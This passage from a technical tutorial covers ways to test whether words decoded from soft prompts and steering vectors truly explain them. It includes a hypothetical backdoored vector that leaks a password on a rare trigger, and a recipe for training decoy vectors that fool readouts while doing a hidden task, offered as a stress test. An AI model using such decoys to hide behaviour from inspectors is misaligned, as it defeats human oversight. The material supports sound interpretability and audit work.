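Hewitt and colleagues introduced the plug-in test under that name in their work on invented words. A raw score is hard to interpret, so they measured how far the words move the model from its ordinary behavior toward a target:

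$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with words} - \text{score with nothing}}{\text{target score} - \text{score with nothing}}$$

Their target was the behavior in the training examples. A test of whether words explain a vector should instead use the vector's own score as the target, which amounts to dividing the words' score by the vector's. The last column gives this ratio.

| Property of the training answers | Gap closed by vector (%) | By description (%) | By first synonym (%) | Description relative to vector (%) |
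|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36 | 39 | −1 | 108 |
| Short | 105 | 110 | 36 | 105 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 | 100 |
| Using "like" a lot | 103 | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 17 | 97 |
| Refusing to help | 95 | 76 | 23 | 80 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 13 | 123 |

The choice of target matters most in the first row. The "long" vector closed only 36 percent of the gap to the training answers, and its description closed 39 percent. The description therefore reproduced all of the vector's effect, though it would look like a failure if compared only with the training answers.

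In the last row, the description made the model's answers more wrong than the vector did. It told the model, among other things, to give random strings of characters, leave sentences incomplete and make spelling mistakes. A grader who scores only wrongness can't tell whether the vector does all of these things. With a long description, one can delete instructions one at a time and see which deletions change the result.

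Passing the test also doesn't mean that people understand the words as the model does. Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" closed about 65 percent of the gap to one-sentence answers. This shows that "lack" shortens Gemma's answers, but an English speaker who took the vector to mean absence would still misunderstand it.

### A worked example with SALVE

Hu and colleagues' figures from the experiment described earlier show how the plug-in test can go wrong. They used SALVE and other methods to search lists of numbers for a hidden instruction to love an animal. GBDA, which learns which tokens are most promising at each position and samples prompts from them, returned gibberish. OPRO returned generic instructions.

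The table gives averages over four animals, with five runs each. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the number lists with each text as its system prompt. The behavior rate is how often the model names the hidden animal as its favorite with that prompt.

| System prompt | Loss | Gap closed (%) | Behavior rate | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| True instruction | 0.410 | 100 | 0.98 | 100 |
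| SALVE's text | 0.437 | 76 | 0.88 | 89 |
| LARGO's text | 0.445 | 69 | 0.80 | 81 |
| GBDA's gibberish | 0.452 | 63 | 0.09 | 5 |
| OPRO's generic text | 0.551 | −25 | 0.09 | 5 |

For SALVE, the share of the loss gap is

$$\frac{0.523 - 0.437}{0.523 - 0.410} = \frac{0.086}{0.113} \approx 76\%$$

and the share of the behavior gap is

$$\frac{0.88 - 0.04}{0.98 - 0.04} = \frac{0.84}{0.94} \approx 89\%$$

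The same calculation gives GBDA 63 percent on loss and 5 percent on behavior. A test on loss alone would have accepted GBDA's gibberish with a pass mark of 60 percent and only narrowly rejected it with a mark of 65 percent. On the owl data, LARGO and GBDA closed similar shares of the loss gap, 62 and 59 percent, but LARGO closed 39 percent of the behavior gap and GBDA closed 5 percent.

Overfitting can't explain this, because Hu and colleagues computed the loss on 500 number lists that they had kept out of the search. GBDA optimized for predicting such lists, and it seems possible to do that without naming the animal. Its best texts for cats and owls contained the word "Animals", and the cat text also contained "loving", so GBDA may have recovered part of the instruction. But GBDA did no better on behavior than OPRO's generic text, so its 5 percent is not a sign of partial success.

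A test should therefore score the words on something that neither the vector's training nor the word search optimized directly. The loss can be enough when it agrees with behavior. When the hidden rule was to write only the digits 6 and 7, a text found by GCG, another token-based search, closed 82 percent of the gap on loss and 80 percent on behavior.

These figures use the true instruction as the target, which makes sense for finding out what produced the data. Testing whether SALVE's text explains the soft prompt would also require the soft prompt's own loss and behavior rate.

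### What a failed plug-in test means

If the words don't reproduce the vector's effect, the simplest explanation is that they are wrong or incomplete. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, the description of the "like" vector reproduced less than a third of its effect. An adequate description exists, because the researchers had generated the training answers by giving a stronger model written instructions to use that style.

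There may also be no short text that can do what the vector does. Kuratov and colleagues' input vectors are an extreme case because they make a model reproduce over a thousand tokens, which no title or summary would do, however accurate. A vector can also set the strength of a behavior more finely than words can, or combine many small tendencies that nobody would think to list.

To decide between these explanations, one can search directly for text that matches the vector's outputs. If the search finds a short text that works, the words in the original readout were at fault. Akar's search found such a text for German answers after the nearest tokens had failed. If a long search finds nothing, there may be no such text, or the search may be too weak. Testing the search on a vector trained to imitate a known sentence helps to show whether it is too weak, because a good text certainly exists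 in that case.

Sometimes a readout has the right words but fails the test because they are in the wrong form or place. "The model avoids long answers" is a description, which a model may treat as information about some other model, while "Avoid long answers" is a request. Words decoded from a soft prompt can go where the soft prompt was, but a steering vector acts at a middle layer, so its words have no natural place in the text. Testers can put them in the system prompt or convert them into a vector first, and a failure may be due to that choice.

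The test also works only for claims about effects. If a readout is used to claim that a hidden state contains a singer's name, writing that name into the prompt need not reproduce everything the state does. For sentence embeddings, the nearest equivalent is to embed the decoded text and compare the result with the original vector, with the limits described earlier.

### Change the thing that the words name

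A plug-in test shows that the words and the vector have similar effects, but they could produce those effects in different ways. To test whether a word names something the model uses, researchers can remove or swap the corresponding direction and check for the change expected if the word is right, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant" in the section on the Jacobian lens. The expected change should be specific, because damaging a hidden state in almost any direction can make answers worse. Removing a random direction, with a change of the same size, can serve as a control.

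An optimized vector $v$ can be split in two. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction that the word names, then

$$v = (v \cdot u)\,u + r$$

where $r$ is the part at right angles to $u$. For $v = (3, 4)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, the named part is $(3, 0)$ and the remainder is $(0, 4)$. One then steers with each part separately, at the length it has in $v$. If the remainder alone has nearly the full effect, the word doesn't explain how the vector works, even if the named part has some effect of its own. The two effects need not add up to the whole, because later layers can combine the parts.

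*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test of this kind on a model trained to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. After training, the model also behaved better when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the related directions undid most of the improvement, so the words were connected to the change in behavior and not just to the model's statements about ethics.

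When a readout returns sentences, one can also test it by changing the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its hidden states suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. One prompt mentioned vodka, which might have been the cause, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They then found faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. This is strong support for the descriptions, because they led the researchers to evidence that could be checked without the describer.

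If the model stores the same information in more than one place, removing one copy may change nothing even when the decoded word is correct. A successful swap confirms only the word tested, not the others on the list.

### Plant an answer and look for it

The tests so far judge one reading of one vector. To find out how often a *method* is right, one needs vectors whose meaning is known in advance:

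1. Write a set of instructions of the kind one expects to find.
2. Train a vector to imitate each instruction, with the same length, starting values and position as the vector of interest.
3. Check that each vector works, since a readout can't recover an instruction that the vector never learned.
4. Add some vectors trained on ordinary data with no special instruction.
5. Run the readout, and have someone who doesn't know the instructions judge the results.

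The vectors with no instruction show how often the readout produces an instruction that isn't there. Hu and colleagues included this kind of control when they applied SALVE to preference data. One language model read each recovered text and predicted five ways a model trained on the data might behave differently. Another judged whether any of the five matched the planted trait. Making five guesses raises the chance of a lucky match, but texts recovered from randomly chosen data scored near zero, so luck contributed little.

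A small number of trials gives only a rough estimate of a method's success rate. SALVE's 18 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from 70 to 97 percent, and a method that fails in all 20 runs might still have a true rate as high as 16 percent.

The planted vectors must also resemble the real one. Hu and colleagues repeated their experiment with number lists from models made to love animals with a steering vector instead of a written instruction. They used nine animals and three models, with four runs of each combination.

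| Result with steered models | Runs |
|---|---|
| The final text named the animal | 22 |
| The search found a text naming the animal but preferred another | 36 |
| No text in the search named the animal | 50 |

The success rate fell from 90 percent on written instructions to 20 percent on steering vectors. In a third of the runs, the right word had turned up, but a text without it predicted the numbers better. The researchers think a prompt may not be able to express everything that steering does. Someone who had tested the method only on written instructions would have trusted it far too much on steering vectors.

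Even the count of 22 successes is generous, because a text passed if it contained the animal's name or a synonym. One text for "dog" asked for a sentence using the words "dog, cat, owner, park, play". Another asked whether all dogs should be neutered. Neither would lead a reader to conclude that the model loves dogs. A stricter judge would pass a text only if it made the correct claim.

### Effects on rare inputs

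A readout can pass all these tests and still fail to describe what a vector does on unusual inputs. Suppose a soft prompt behaves exactly like "Be concise" except on one input in a thousand, where it makes the model leak a password. The exception can change an average success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

Looking at each output separately helps, but only if the test includes such an input. If a fraction $f$ of inputs triggers the effect, the probability that $n$ random inputs all miss it is

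$$(1 - f)^n$$

For $f = 0.001$, a test with 1,000 inputs misses the effect 37 percent of the time, and reducing this to 5 percent takes about 3,000 inputs. If someone chose the trigger phrase because it is rare, even millions of ordinary inputs may not include it.

Averages can also hide more common failures. In Nadaf's study, steering almost never lowered a task's average accuracy, and it raised accuracy by 25 to 41 points on average, depending on the model. Nadaf points out that steering could still have made some individual examples worse. A gain of 30 points could mean that 30 answers in 100 became right, or that 40 became right and 10 became wrong.

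Someone who suspects a particular effect should therefore test for it directly. For the earlier résumé prompt, this means submitting pairs of résumés that are identical except for details indicating the applicant's group, and comparing the rankings within each pair. This method can't rule out effects that nobody has thought to test for.

### Try to fool the readout

If the vector comes from a stranger, or if a wrong reading would be costly, it is worth trying to build a vector that passes the tests while doing something else. Khashabi and colleagues did this for nearest-token decoding by adding a penalty to the training objective. The same recipe works in principle for any readout through which one can compute gradients:

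$$\min_v \; \text{loss}(v;\, \text{hidden task}) + \gamma \cdot \text{mismatch}(\text{readout}(v),\, \text{reassuring words})$$

For a lens, the mismatch could be the difference between the token probabilities the lens gives for $v$ and those it gives for a harmless vector. For self-description, it could be how low a probability the model assigns to a reassuring answer when someone asks it about $v$.

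The plug-in test needs a different kind of decoy, a vector trained to match the outputs of "Be concise" on ordinary inputs but do something else whenever a secret phrase appears. "Be concise" would then pass the test on ordinary inputs because it accurately describes the vector's behavior there.

If the attempt succeeds with little loss of performance on the hidden task, the readout can't be used to show that a vector from an untrusted source is harmless. It may still be useful for vectors you trained yourself, where nobody is trying to deceive you. A failed attempt is harder to interpret because a more skillful attacker might succeed, so a report should state how much effort went into it.

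A readout can also mislead when there is no attacker. LARGO's best-scoring text for the owl data was about cats, so a user who kept only that text would have reported the wrong animal.

### Which test catches which error

| Test | Errors it catches | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Other seeds, measures, starting values and layers | Words that depend on one arbitrary choice | Mistakes that recur every time, such as hubs and stock answers |
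| Random, untrained and unrelated vectors; frequent tokens | Hubs, leftovers from the starting values, filler | Words specific to the vector but wrong about its effect |
| Control tasks and mismatched vectors | Answers from a decoder's memory or general knowledge | Correct information that the model doesn't use |
| Plug-in test on the training loss | Words that don't help to predict the data | Gibberish optimized for the same loss |
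| Plug-in test on other behavior | Plausible words without the vector's effect | Extra claims in a long description; effects on rare inputs |
| Removing or swapping what a word names | Words for information that the model doesn't use | Other directions with the same effect |
| Planted answers | Methods that often miss the answer or invent one | Failures on vectors unlike the planted ones |
| Inputs chosen for a suspected effect | Harm that an average hides | Triggers that nobody thought to try |
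| A deliberate decoy | Readouts that a dishonest supplier could fool | Attacks more skillful than the one tried |
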